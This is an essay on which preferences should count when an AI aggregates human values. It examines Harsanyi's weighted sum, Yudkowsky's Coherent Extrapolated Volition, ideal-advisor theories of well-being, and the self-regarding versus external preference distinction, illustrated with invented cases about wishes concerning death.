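# Which preferences should count when human values are aggregated: preferences about oneself, preferences against survival, and distorted preferences

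## How preferences enter a value-aggregation proposal

Value aggregation is the combining of many people's preferences or values into one ranking or goal to act on. Elections and markets do this roughly, and welfare economists do it in theory. Since 2004, some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a very powerful AI system should do it on behalf of everyone alive. Whoever designs such a scheme has to decide which preferences to include, and the decision is hardest for preferences about whether somebody goes on living.

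Here are three invented examples. Margaret has a failing heart and declines an operation that would probably give her several more years. Paul wants a rival dead. Henry, who is ill and depends on his daughter, says he wants to die because he feels he is a burden to her.

Here, a person prefers A to B when she ranks A above B. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, describe the standard set-up of social choice theory, the study of how groups decide. It consists of voters, alternatives and each voter's ranking of the alternatives, sometimes with numbers for how strongly the voter feels. A preference is satisfied when the world turns out the way its holder ranked higher, whether or not she feels satisfied. For example, if Paul wants his rival to die, his preference is satisfied when the rival dies, even if Paul never hears of it.

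### The weighted sum

The simplest way to combine preferences is to give each person i a number uᵢ for each option, multiply it by a weight wᵢ, and add up:

W = Σ wᵢuᵢ

The option with the highest W is chosen. The utilities come from choices between gambles, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. For Margaret, the best outcome (recovery without surgery) is set at 1 and the worst (an operation that fails slowly) at 0. If going home untreated seems to her exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, then going home has a utility of 0.7 for her. If the operation on offer has a utility of 0.5 by the same method, she prefers going home by a margin of 0.2.

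The best-known defence of summing utilities is in the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi assumed that each person's ranking of risky prospects and the overall ranking all obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the overall ranking matches the individual rankings whenever they all agree. He showed that the overall ranking must then order prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

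Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the adding-up by comparing two coin tosses. Ann might get an apple, worth a on her scale, and Bob might get a strawberry, worth s on his. In the first toss, heads gives both of them their fruit and tails gives both their worst outcome. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his worst outcome, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann her worst outcome. Each of them faces the same odds in both tosses, so the tosses are equally good. If the overall value of both getting their worst outcome is set at 0, then the overall value x of both getting their fruit must equal the value of Ann's apple alone plus the value of Bob's strawberry alone. So x = wa + vs, where w is the overall value of Ann having her best outcome while Bob has his worst, and v is the value of the reverse.

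Harsanyi's 1955 assumptions do not require the weights to be positive. Positive weights require the further assumption that a prospect is better overall whenever it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. The theorem also leaves open what uᵢ measures, which matters more here. Harsanyi wrote about what people prefer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, following John Broome, restate the theorem in terms of what is good for people, and they point out that it assumes nothing about what well-being consists in. The death of Paul's rival raises Paul's u if u measures preference, but if u measures what is good for Paul, the death raises it only if it does him some good. Two people can therefore accept every axiom and still disagree about whether Paul's hatred counts.

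The sum raises a different problem in Margaret's case. Suppose that u measures preference, that the weights are equal and the scales comparable, and that each of her four children prefers by a margin of 0.1 that she have the operation. Their margins add up to 0.4 against her 0.2, so W is higher if she has the surgery she has refused. The sum gives her preference no extra weight for being about her own heart.

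### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal to aggregate the values of all humanity comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay about what a superintelligent machine should aim at. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), starts with a case in which a man asks for something that won't get him what he wants. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's view, a helper who knows this and gives Fred box A has done what he asked but has not helped him.

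In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, wrongly guessing that it holds the diamond, which is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B, which he would have chosen had he known better, his volition. Extrapolating from decision to volition means working out what a person would want if they knew more, thought more and were more like the person they wish to be. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the proposal that an AI should do this for everyone and act on the points where the results agree.

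Yudkowsky states the proposal in what he calls poetic terms and explains each clause. "Knew more" covers errors of fact like Fred's. "Thought faster" covers more and better thinking. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might, after another week of thought, prefer a much simpler plan. "Were more the people we wished we were" includes a person's judgement of their own desires, so a murderous wish of Fred's would not count if he would disown it once his hatred had lessened. "Had grown up farther together" adds the influence people have on one another, since nobody's opinions develop in isolation. Philosophers have long disputed whether a person improved in all these ways still speaks for the original.

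The remaining clauses concern what the AI does with the results. It should act where the extrapolations converge and where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere", and leave options open where it cannot predict what humanity will decide. It should also extrapolate and interpret as people would wish it to, so Fred has a say over which of his desires count towards his volition, and the procedure may rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

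Extrapolation can go wrong or give no answer, and Yudkowsky has three rough measures for this. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow and no way of knowing more. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a wish at short distance, need long education and argument before a wish at medium distance became obvious in hindsight, and find a wish at long distance incomprehensible. Fred's diamond is at short distance. Margaret's request for the operation is also at short distance if she would make it as soon as someone corrected a mistake about its risks. If she would make it only after years of philosophy, it is much farther from anything she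 now wants.

A weighted sum also needs something like extrapolation, at least if it rests on Harsanyi's theorem. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that a well-designed AI should maximise such a sum. One commenter objected that human preferences are not as orderly as the axioms require, and another replied that an extrapolation phase would presumably make them orderly first. The post also assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. Its author concedes that without this assumption there would be an incentive to create, destroy or modify people to make the total more favourable.

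Yudkowsky defines CEV in terms of coherence, meaning strong agreement among many people whose extrapolated wishes are neither muddled nor spread, with no strong disagreement from others. He never writes this as a sum. Coherence depends on how many people agree, how strongly they feel, and how settled their philosophies are. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, applies this to animals: a minority who care a great deal about animal suffering could prevail over a majority who gain little from it. But strong feeling adds as much weight to a hatred that survives extrapolation as it does to compassion.

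CEV also differs from a weighted sum, which always produces a ranking, because it may produce no result on a given question. The AI should then leave the matter alone. In Arbital's example, people may agree that they do not want a machine to destroy them but never agree about pizza toppings, in which case the AI should prevent the destruction and not interfere with the toppings.

Yudkowsky also wanted "no" to need less agreement than "yes". The AI needs less consensus to steer away from a narrow range of futures than from a wide one, but more consensus to steer toward a narrow range than toward a wide one. Spread, muddle and distance weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". His example is remote future selves who will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody now can follow. That is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it may not be a reason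 to fill people's lives with cheesecake. Such a rule would help Paul's rival, since banning one killing rules out very little of the future. Margaret might like it less, because it mainly lets wiser selves stop people from doing what they would predictably regret, and somebody could argue that her refusal is something she would regret.

A few pages later, Yudkowsky worried that requiring broad agreement would make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He moved his rules about coherence and influence, including the asymmetry, out of the "initial dynamic", the procedure the programmers would actually start, and placed them among the optional arrangements of a world people might enjoy living in. They could return only if they did not obstruct revision, so the asymmetry was no longer a safeguard built into CEV. In the same passage, he called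 the essay "already obsolete" two days after writing it, although a note at the front adds that the text is not far from the mark.

Yudkowsky later became much more doubtful about using CEV soon. Arbital presents it as a possible target for a project's second AI, after a first one built for limited tasks. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to go badly, he calls CEV "unworkable" on a first try at artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better), because the machine would have to learn something too complicated to get right the first time. These doubts are about engineering and don't settle which wishes a working system should act on.

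### Where a preference can be filtered

Philosophers use "laundering" to mean removing or correcting certain preferences before aggregation. A designer can launder preferences according to who holds them, what they are about, or how they arose, such as from a threat or a false belief. In the weighted sum, excluding a person deletes their whole term, while screening by content or origin keeps the term but changes its uᵢ.

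Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), who is not the Baum of Baum and Slavkovik, divided up the designer's choices earlier. His *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) distinguishes standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). It argues that designers must settle all three at the outset because they cannot "let the AI figure it out". Baum and Slavkovik agree that aggregation relocates moral choices without avoiding them. Seth Baum's scheme has no separate category for the content or origin of preferences. He discusses murderers and other dangerous people under standing, where he compares excluding them to disenfranchising convicted felons and warns that ideas of who is mad or unfit have changed greatly over time. Exclusion is also too broad, because it would discard Paul's wish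 to stay alive himself and his views on everything else, along with his hatred.

Arbital's version of CEV would include every living human, even small children and members of uncontacted tribes, but not animals or the dead. The argument is that "everyone now alive" is a simple line that people can agree on without conflict, and that the living can extend consideration to others if, on reflection, they would want to. A commenter on the page doubted that any one line would seem obvious to everyone, since the rich might propose weighting people by present influence and parents of large families might argue for considering future generations.

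Yudkowsky refuses to let the programmers filter preferences by content. To the suggestion that the AI extrapolate compassion and ignore hatred, he replies that somebody had to judge compassion better, so the AI should extrapolate that capacity for judgement. He also refuses to put a bill of rights into the initial dynamic, though he guesses that its successor will have one, because he says that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. This position is not quite stable, since he also says that he would decline to help people get some things even if they coherently wanted them, and he thinks it proper for a CEV to decline too. Arbital describes a fallback in case the project's contributors, once extrapolated, would reject the result. The AI would then run the extrapolation again, leaving out any decision process that would care nothing for others if given unchecked power.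 This filters for character more than for content, and it is far from clear that it would exclude Paul, who may hate one man and treat everybody else decently.

CEV deals with the origins of preferences mainly through extrapolation, since a wish that rests on a mistake should disappear when the person knows more. Deliberate interference is a harder case because it can shape the values from which extrapolation starts. Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could manipulate a society's values to bias an AI that follows them. GCRI's summary of the paper adds that they could also change who exists to be counted, through fertility policy or genocide.

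These filters raise different questions for Margaret, Paul and Henry. Hardly anyone would deny Margaret standing, and if she understands the operation, nothing about how she reached her view is suspicious. The question in her case is whether other people's wishes, or a wiser version of herself, may override her choice about her own body. Paul may know all the facts and have hated his rival steadily for twenty years, so his wish could easily pass a test of its origins. If it should not count, the reason must be what he wishes for.

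Henry's wish, like Margaret's, is about his own life, but the reason he gives raises doubt about whether the wish is really his. His daughter may far prefer having him to having her evenings free. If so, he is mistaken, as Fred is about box A, and telling him might be enough. Or she may really be exhausted, with no other help available, in which case more knowledge would change neither his wish nor the doubt about it. A scheme that refused every preference for an earlier death would exclude Paul's wish, Henry's wish and very likely Margaret's refusal, although the other two don't share the problem with Paul's.

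## What a better-informed self would want

Henry may be wrong about what his daughter wants. If he is, we should arguably count the preference he would have if he knew better, which philosophers call an idealised preference. They developed the idea mostly as a theory of what is good for a person, long before anyone proposed it for a machine. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) traces it back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874 and examines whether the objections to it also count against CEV.

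### Three versions of the informed self

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed that "good" should mean "rational to desire". He counted a desire as rational if the person would have it after "cognitive psychotherapy". Velleman (1988) describes the procedure in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*. The person draws on the science of the day, other facts supported by publicly accessible evidence, and logic. She then repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the information that would affect a particular desire. If Margaret repeatedly goes over the survival figures, the weeks in intensive care and the likely state of her heart in two years, and still wants to go home, her wish is rational in Brandt's sense.

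If the test relies on the science of the day, smoking could have been good for a man in 1925 and bad for his grandson, even if their lungs were the same. Loeb (1995), in *Full-information theories of individual good*, objects that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on when she lives. Giving her complete information creates a different problem, because people who know everything have different needs from people who don't. In Muehlhauser and Williamson's example, it may be good for a filmgoer to look up the session times, but a fully informed version of her wouldn't want to, since she would already know them.

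Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this by turning the informed self into an adviser. The adviser, A+, is a person A given unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his own body, mind, circumstances and history. A+ considers what he would want A to want if he were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. Something is good for A if it satisfies an interest of this kind.

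Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed self, knows this. He also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear liquids, but would still want himself, in Lonnie's place, to want them. In Railton's view, the clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus would want him to want them. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want this.

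CEV begins with a similar operation on each person. Arbital's account predicts that better self-knowledge would bring some gain in self-control, but leaves open which parts of a person should control the others. Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish idealising, which specifies what the improved person is like (for instance, that she makes no logical errors), from extrapolating, which specifies a process that starts from the actual person and need not make her ideal.

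CEV also gives each person a say over which of their desires and traits count, through the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". In Yudkowsky's ordering, the AI asks "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" before it asks what Fred's volition wants. Brandt exposes every desire to the facts, and Railton's A+ judges A's wants, but neither theory lets the person choose which desires go into the process.

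It is unclear whether the present Fred or an extrapolated Fred should decide which of his desires to include. The present Fred could strike out his conscience as easily as his malice. An extrapolated Fred might choose better, but the AI would have to extrapolate him from desires that nobody had yet screened. Yudkowsky requires the result to be consistent under reflection. One way to make this precise is to start with a set of desires D, extrapolate the person from D, and let E(D) be the set of desires that the extrapolated person would want included. The result is consistent when E(D) = D.

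For Paul, who wants his rival dead, this equation may have two solutions. If the AI includes his hatred, the extrapolated Paul may see it as a fair judgement on a bad man and want to keep it. If the AI leaves it out, the extrapolated Paul may not want it back. Both solutions would be consistent, but an AI that starts from Paul as he is will probably reach the one that keeps the hatred.

### From mistaken means to mistaken ends

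Loeb finds two intuitions behind full-information theories. The first is that nothing can be good for a person unless it is linked to what does or could motivate her. The second is that the motives she would have if informed are better than the ones she has in ignorance. Anyone who thinks that friendship or knowledge is good for people whether or not they could ever care about it will reject the first intuition, and will treat an informed self as at best a guide to such goods.

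Mistakes about means, like Fred's guess about the diamond, are the easiest support for the second intuition. Hardly anyone objects to correcting them, but they support idealising less than they seem to, because the correction relies on an end the person already has. *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy 1999) defends an account of well-being that does without hypothetical desires. On such a view, Lonnie's actual wish to feel better is enough to make the milk a bad choice, so we don't need to imagine a Lonnie-Plus.

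Ignorance can arguably distort people's ends as well as their choice of means. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a man who would love the taste of pineapple. If he has never tried it, he may not desire that taste, and his informed self seems to know something about his good that his present desires don't reflect. One can reply that he already wants pleasant tastes in general, so pineapple is only a means to them. That reply is less convincing when the missing good is more important, as with someone who has never known close friendship and does not miss it.

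A forum post, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues that knowledge can replace a person's ends instead of serving them. A hunter-gatherer who wants to kill game and become chief might, with a different education, have become a mathematician absorbed in abstract puzzles. The post denies that he "really" wanted mathematics all along. One commenter replied that the informed self should say what the earlier self ought to want, not what the informed self wants, much as you might recommend a film you have no wish to see again. This works for the film, but the mathematician would have to judge a hunting life by standards that his education has changed.

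In a 2005 paper quoted at length in a comment on Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks desires make things good should idealise them. We check that a watch has a good battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and the battery would not matter. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why the desires she would have under better conditions should count for more than the ones she has.

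Muehlhauser and Williamson answer this on behalf of CEV by saying that extrapolating an individual is a way for an AI to find out, accurately enough, what is of value to that person, and is not meant to define value. The AI would then idealise for the same reason that we change the battery. But this leaves open what the AI is finding out, and Arbital's own account identifies what is right, for a given speaker at a given time, with that speaker's extrapolated volition. A defender of CEV could say that a working system only approximates this perfect extrapolation. The perfect extrapolation would then be a definition after all, and it would face the objections that Muehlhauser and Williamson hoped to leave to philosophers.

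The argument also works only if there is a fact about what the fully informed person would want and that fact has authority for the actual person. The most influential attacks on both assumptions are about thirty years old. More recently, *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) challenges Railton's step from what the informed self wants the actual self to desire to what is good for the actual self.

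### Comparing lives from one vantage point

Even Brandt's modest procedure may not have a single result. Margaret could learn about the operation from a table of survival rates, a film of the surgery, or an afternoon with a man who had it and now goes fishing. All three are accurate, but they could leave her wanting different things. Brandt requires her to represent the facts vividly and repeatedly, but this does not determine which form she should use, since the film and the conversation are both vivid. The procedure is also not quite as value-free as he claimed. The book chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* points out that the procedure favors self-scrutiny and analysis over spontaneous self-expression, though the chapter does not consider this a serious fault.

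The difficulty grows when the adviser has to compare whole lives. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains the attraction of what she calls "Ideal Advisor" accounts. It lies in the prospect that a person could see beyond her limited outlook to every life open to her, and so rank lives that have no obvious common measure. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable.

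Muehlhauser and Williamson separate Sobel's case into four objections. One is that a single person has too many voices. Margaret's outlook at forty differs from her outlook at eighty, so the informed versions of her at those ages may give different advice. Choosing one version looks arbitrary, and weighing them against each other raises the same problem that economists have in comparing different people.

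Two more objections concern experience. Sobel holds that a person has to live some lives to judge them, and that living one life can leave her unable to live another without bias. A woman who spends forty years in a convent and then forty in a casino may judge the two differently from a woman who does it the other way round. If the order matters, there is no single answer to what a person would want if she had experienced all the lives open to her. Railton suggested that a large change in belief could be built up from small ones, whose effects on desire we understand fairly well, but he admitted that the order making no difference was a big "if".

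Perhaps the adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that remembering the convent and the casino together is not much like living in either, so the adviser may misjudge both. The sudden return of the memories may also drive her mad, and an adviser who could stay sane through it may be too unlike the original person to set a standard for her.

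Preferences can be unstable even when order has no effect. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines that you would prefer to be unmarried if you married, and married if you stayed single. You can know both facts and still have no fixed preference to guide your choice.

Rosati's own objections are about the adviser's character. Norlin's (1995) review of her paper illustrates them with a tactless woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, her adviser needs empathy, which the woman lacks. The woman may then care no more about what her adviser wants than someone who hates chocolate cares that an imaginary chocolate-loving self would order the pie. If the adviser can fully appreciate both an empathetic life and an obtuse one, she must be so changeable that she has no personality left on which to base a preference between them. *Integrity,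 the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* states the more general idea behind these objections, that the standards by which we judge how well a person's life goes must not be alien to her own ends.

Muehlhauser and Williamson reply with a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of Margaret, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and some of them vote and trade with one another. This combines their views without anyone having to live every life or forget any. But no member can compare her life with all the others, and whoever picks the members may decide the result. If most of the possible lives would drive Margaret mad, picking members at random would lead to what Muehlhauser and Williamson call "a vote by the mad". They add that we might have duties to the simulated members. One commenter asked why a parliament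 should settle comparisons within a person when few people accept it as the final way to settle comparisons between people.

Another reply to Sobel is to expect less precision. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues in *Against utilitarianism* that Sobel's case requires the adviser never to err, and that no moral theory could meet that demand. Gwern also discusses two theses that support this reply. Stephen Campbell thinks that the adviser can compare lives roughly, two at a time, as we compare flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa thinks that she can know the facts about a life without adopting the outlook of the person living it. I accept that rough comparison works for ice cream, but I am less sure that it works for lives.

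A rough comparison is less reassuring when someone must choose between an operation and dying at home. Tupa's reply also weakens the case for correcting ends, since the pineapple example seemed to show that the man could learn what he was missing only by tasting it.

In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky gives a reason for the adviser not to fully adopt the outlook of the lives she judges. He says that if he became addicted to heroin he would think heroin a great idea, but he does not want an AI to treat that predictable craving as a reason to give it to him. He would rather the AI judged the future experience by his current values. This protects him from the preferences addiction would create, but making his current values decisive also leaves the AI less scope to correct them.

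Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require full information. A theory could instead ask what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing, and Rosati might accept that. Rosati writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. This standard suits Margaret's case, because her adviser would need little more than frank information from a cardiologist and a quiet week to consider it. But it will leave some deep mistakes uncorrected, including any that a person could discover only by becoming someone quite different.

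In his 1997 master's thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu tries to restore the authority of those judgments without giving up the requirement of full information. He argues that a person's ideals about what sort of person to be are already part of what motivates her, so a fully informed adviser who acts on them is not a stranger to her. This argument would work for a tactless woman who wishes she were kinder, but not for one who is content as she is.

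### The adviser who recommends death

Sobel's remaining objection concerns survival. In this example, George has a dull job, a garden and a bad knee, and he likes being alive. George-Plus, his better-informed self, has known every life George could have had, including some with far more understanding and pleasure. When George-Plus considers what he would want if he became George, he may feel as George would about severe brain damage, and prefer to die. By Railton's definition, death would then be good for George, and his wish to live would be a mistake.

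As Muehlhauser and Williamson point out, Sobel objects to how George-Plus judges George's life, which is by how far it falls below his own. Nothing about the job, the garden or the knee has made the life bad. Sobel is not objecting merely to an adviser recommending death, since death may sometimes be good for a person. This is a danger for CEV because it is supposed to act on agreement, and most people's extrapolated selves would agree if they reacted as George-Plus does.

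Railton's wording offers some protection, because A+ has to consider A's actual condition, including A's tastes. If George-Plus could fully imagine being George, with no memory of anything grander, the garden might look perfectly good to him. But Railton concedes in a footnote that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his present desires aside. Railton compares this to an instrument that disturbs what it measures, and says that we need a "perturbation theory" to allow for the disturbance, but he does not supply one. And if George-Plus did fully take on George's outlook, he would also take on its blind spots.

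In the same comment, Yudkowsky says George-Plus sees George's life as a terrible fall because people judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand, and losses typically hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. Experimenters can exploit this to make people's preferences circular. An AI would therefore have to convert such judgements into consistent values for outcomes anyway, and George-Plus would then no longer see George's life that way.

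An example with invented numbers shows how far this fixes the problem. Let being dead score 0, George's life 30 and George-Plus's life 100, and let losses count double. For George-Plus, becoming George is a loss of 70, which counts as −140. If he also treats death as a loss, it is a loss of 100 and counts as −200, so he would still rather become George than die. He recommends death only if he scores it as 0 instead of as a loss, perhaps because nobody would be left to feel the loss. Yudkowsky's conversion removes the doubling and the comparison with George-Plus, which leaves 30 for life against 0 for death. But this result depends on the initial assumption that George's life is better than being dead. If the AI had scored death at 40, the recommendation would still be death after the conversion.

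The conversion may also remove something a person wants to keep. Margaret might mind having declined from her earlier health more than she minds the level of disability itself. If an AI treats every such judgement as an inconsistency, it discards one of her reasons for refusing the operation, which she might well endorse on reflection.

Another commenter thought that George-Plus should recommend raising George to his own level, and that this must be possible if someone has already produced George-Plus. But predicting what an improved George would say may be much easier than improving a living man, and George may not want to be improved. If he refuses, the AI is left with George-Plus's ranking of the other two options, which may still put death above George's ordinary life.

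Gwern dismisses the scenario as anthropomorphism, because an ideal moral system need not despise anyone for being limited. That is a fair point about machines, but George-Plus was supposed to have authority over George because he *is* George, with better information. The less George-Plus reacts as George would after such experiences, the weaker his claim to speak for George.

Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that their parliament may not escape this objection. If all its members have lived similarly superior lives, they share the bias, and voting will not cancel it. An adviser who knows the facts of George's life but has never experienced a superior one would avoid the bias, but would have the drawback already noted for limited information. We can test any adviser who recommends death by holding the facts about the patient fixed and varying how good the adviser's own life has been. If the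 advice changes, it came from the comparison between the two lives. Margaret's refusal would probably pass, since it depends on her heart and on what the operation would put her through.

### Whether information removes cruelty

Some cruel wishes rest on ignorance. Arbital describes someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time. Someone else believes he wants to outlaw green shoes out of goodness of heart, but would change his mind if he saw the bitterness in a printout of his own emotions. Both people already care about something the cruelty damages, such as peace or their own good motives.

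Yudkowsky's Fred, who would disown his wish to kill once his hatred had lessened, is a similar case. Fred says he wants Steve dead because Steve hurts people, but the AI sees in his mind that this is a rationalisation. It also sees that he believes hatred is never a proper reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a hope that would deepen over the years. The conclusion that Fred would disown his wish to kill depends mostly on his own wish to be free of hatred, which Paul may not share.

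Brandt thought that people who had gone through cognitive psychotherapy would choose to live under a utilitarian moral code. In a parallel criticism, *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that they would choose it mainly because they were benevolent to begin with. Railton does not expect information to do much better. His example is Hume's "sensible knave", who understands what justice is and why other people value it, but asks why that should matter to him. The knave has made no factual or logical mistake. Railton even allows that some people may be made in such a way that they need unattractive things to flourish. He would call a cruel desire morally bad, but would not rule out that satisfying it could be good for the person who has it.

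A better-informed Paul with no other motive to stop him may be more dangerous. Railton's A+ chooses the means to his ends flawlessly, and under Yudkowsky's clause "thought faster", the banana-seeker can replace an elaborate rig with a simple one. Both improvements would help Paul find an easier way to kill his rival.

Truly vivid knowledge might have to include what the rival's death would be like for him and his family, and some people probably couldn't take this in and still want him dead. But a skilled torturer may understand pain very well, and that understanding may be part of what he enjoys. If the designer requires the informed Paul to sympathise with his rival too, Paul's hatred may well go, but the designer has then given him a new concern as well as new facts. We can then ask Rosati's question again: why should the Paul who lacks that sympathy accept this adviser as his own?

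## Preferences about oneself and preferences about others

If knowing more would not remove Paul's hatred, a designer could still disregard his wish because of what it is about. His wish is an external preference, which is a preference about what other people have, do or undergo. Margaret's refusal of the operation is a self-regarding preference, which is about the holder's own life. Some philosophers made this distinction to work out which satisfied desires make a person's own life go better, and others to work out which preferences can justify a public decision. They did not all define it the same way.

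### Which desires bear on a person's own good

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger, in most retellings on a train, who has an illness that everyone believes is fatal. Parfit feels sympathy for the stranger and strongly wants them to recover. The two never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. If every satisfied desire is good for the person who has it, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. Parfit found this implausible and thought a view he called the Success Theory, which counts only a person's desires about their own life, was better.

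It isn't obvious which desires are about oneself. A mother who wants her son to do well has a desire about him. If she wants to have brought him up well, her desire is about herself, even though it is satisfied only if he turns out well.

*Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* (Overvold, 1980) offers a more exact test. A desire bears on a person's self-interest only if the desired outcome logically requires her to exist when it occurs. The stranger could recover even if Parfit did not exist, so Parfit's desire for the recovery fails the test. Parfit could not enjoy the news of the recovery unless he existed, so a desire for that enjoyment passes.

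Overvold wanted a theory of a person's good that allows for self-sacrifice. In his example, a man of modest means wants above all for his four sons to attend an expensive college, and his one real asset is a large life insurance policy. He kills himself, disguising it as an accident, and all four sons finish college and live happily. If a person's good consists in getting what he most wants when fully informed, the man's death was best for him and he sacrificed nothing. The same would be true of anyone who knowingly gave something up. If the theory instead counts only what the man wanted for himself, and not his desire about his sons, he lost a great deal.

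Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, thinks the restriction excludes too much. If a fan's dearest wish tonight is that her team should win, and it wins, it would be hard to defend a desire theory on which nothing went well for her. Heathwood would keep all her desires and change how the theory ranks lives. The ranking would depend on the total satisfactions and frustrations in each life, rather than on which life the father prefers at the moment of choice. A long life with decades of satisfied desires can then be better for him than the short one he prefers, in which case he does make a sacrifice. This rescues the desire theory, but a designer who used Heathwood's measure in the weighted sum would score the long life as better for the father even though his own informed choice was the short one.

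Overvold criticized Richard Brandt's early theory, and Brandt at first accepted the criticism. Later, in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, he called the restriction counterintuitive and rejected the whole desire-satisfaction theory.

Overvold's test also gives odd results for wishes about death. Margaret would not have to exist next year to be dead then, so a wish to be dead by then would have no bearing on her self-interest. Her aversion to weeks in intensive care would count, because she would have to be alive to go through them. Paul's wish that his rival die fails the test, but a wish to kill his rival passes, because Paul would have to be there to do it. Overvold built the test to explain sacrifice. If a designer used it to filter preferences, it would let through the wish to kill, which is the more alarming of the two.

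### Dworkin's line

*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences in public decisions. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of some goods or opportunities, and an external preference is for the assignment of goods and opportunities to others. Dworkin's example is a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference. He may also favour it because he despises black people and dislikes seeing the races mix, which is an external preference. Dworkin would count only the personal preference.

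The definitions depend on what a "good" is. As Chang points out, if having one's external preferences satisfied is itself a good, then every external preference is also a personal one. Dworkin must mean something narrower by "good", perhaps only the physical and sensory experiences of the person who has the preference.

Dworkin held that the only defensible form of utilitarianism would count personal preferences alone. He thought people find utilitarianism attractive because it treats everyone's wishes equally. If external preferences also count, a person's chance of getting what he wants depends partly on how much other people like him or approve of his way of life. Dworkin called this a form of double counting.

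### The pool and the theatre

H. L. A. Hart attacked that phrase in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), reprinted in Nino's *Rights* (1992). He used Dworkin's example of a swimmer who wants a pool and a neighbour who doesn't swim but supports him.

Suppose a village of nine people can afford either a pool or a theatre. Three swimmers want the pool and four theatregoers want the theatre. Two neighbours, who would use neither, want the pool for the swimmers' sake. Each person's preference has a strength of 10 points.

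| What the village counts | Pool | Theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preferences only | 30 | 40 |
| All preferences | 50 | 40 |
| Personal preferences, plus 4 points of pleasure for each neighbour | 38 | 40 |
| Personal preferences, plus 6 points of pleasure for each neighbour | 42 | 40 |

Dworkin objects that when the village counts every preference, the theatregoers lose because the swimmers have more friends. Hart replies that nobody has voted twice. Double counting would mean giving a Brahmin's preference twice the weight of an Untouchable's. Here each of the nine people is counted once, and if the village excludes the neighbours' preferences, it counts only seven people. Hart calls this "undercounting" and thinks it is presumably just as bad as double counting.

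The last two rows of the table follow a distinction that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng draws in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999). The "minding effect" is being made happier by seeing others happy or helping them to be happy. The "concerning effect" is caring about their welfare without being any happier for it. Ng would include the minding effect in social decisions and exclude the concerning effect as multiple counting. So the village has to find out how much of each neighbour's 10 points is pleasure. If 4 points are pleasure, the theatre still wins, but if 6 are, the pool wins.

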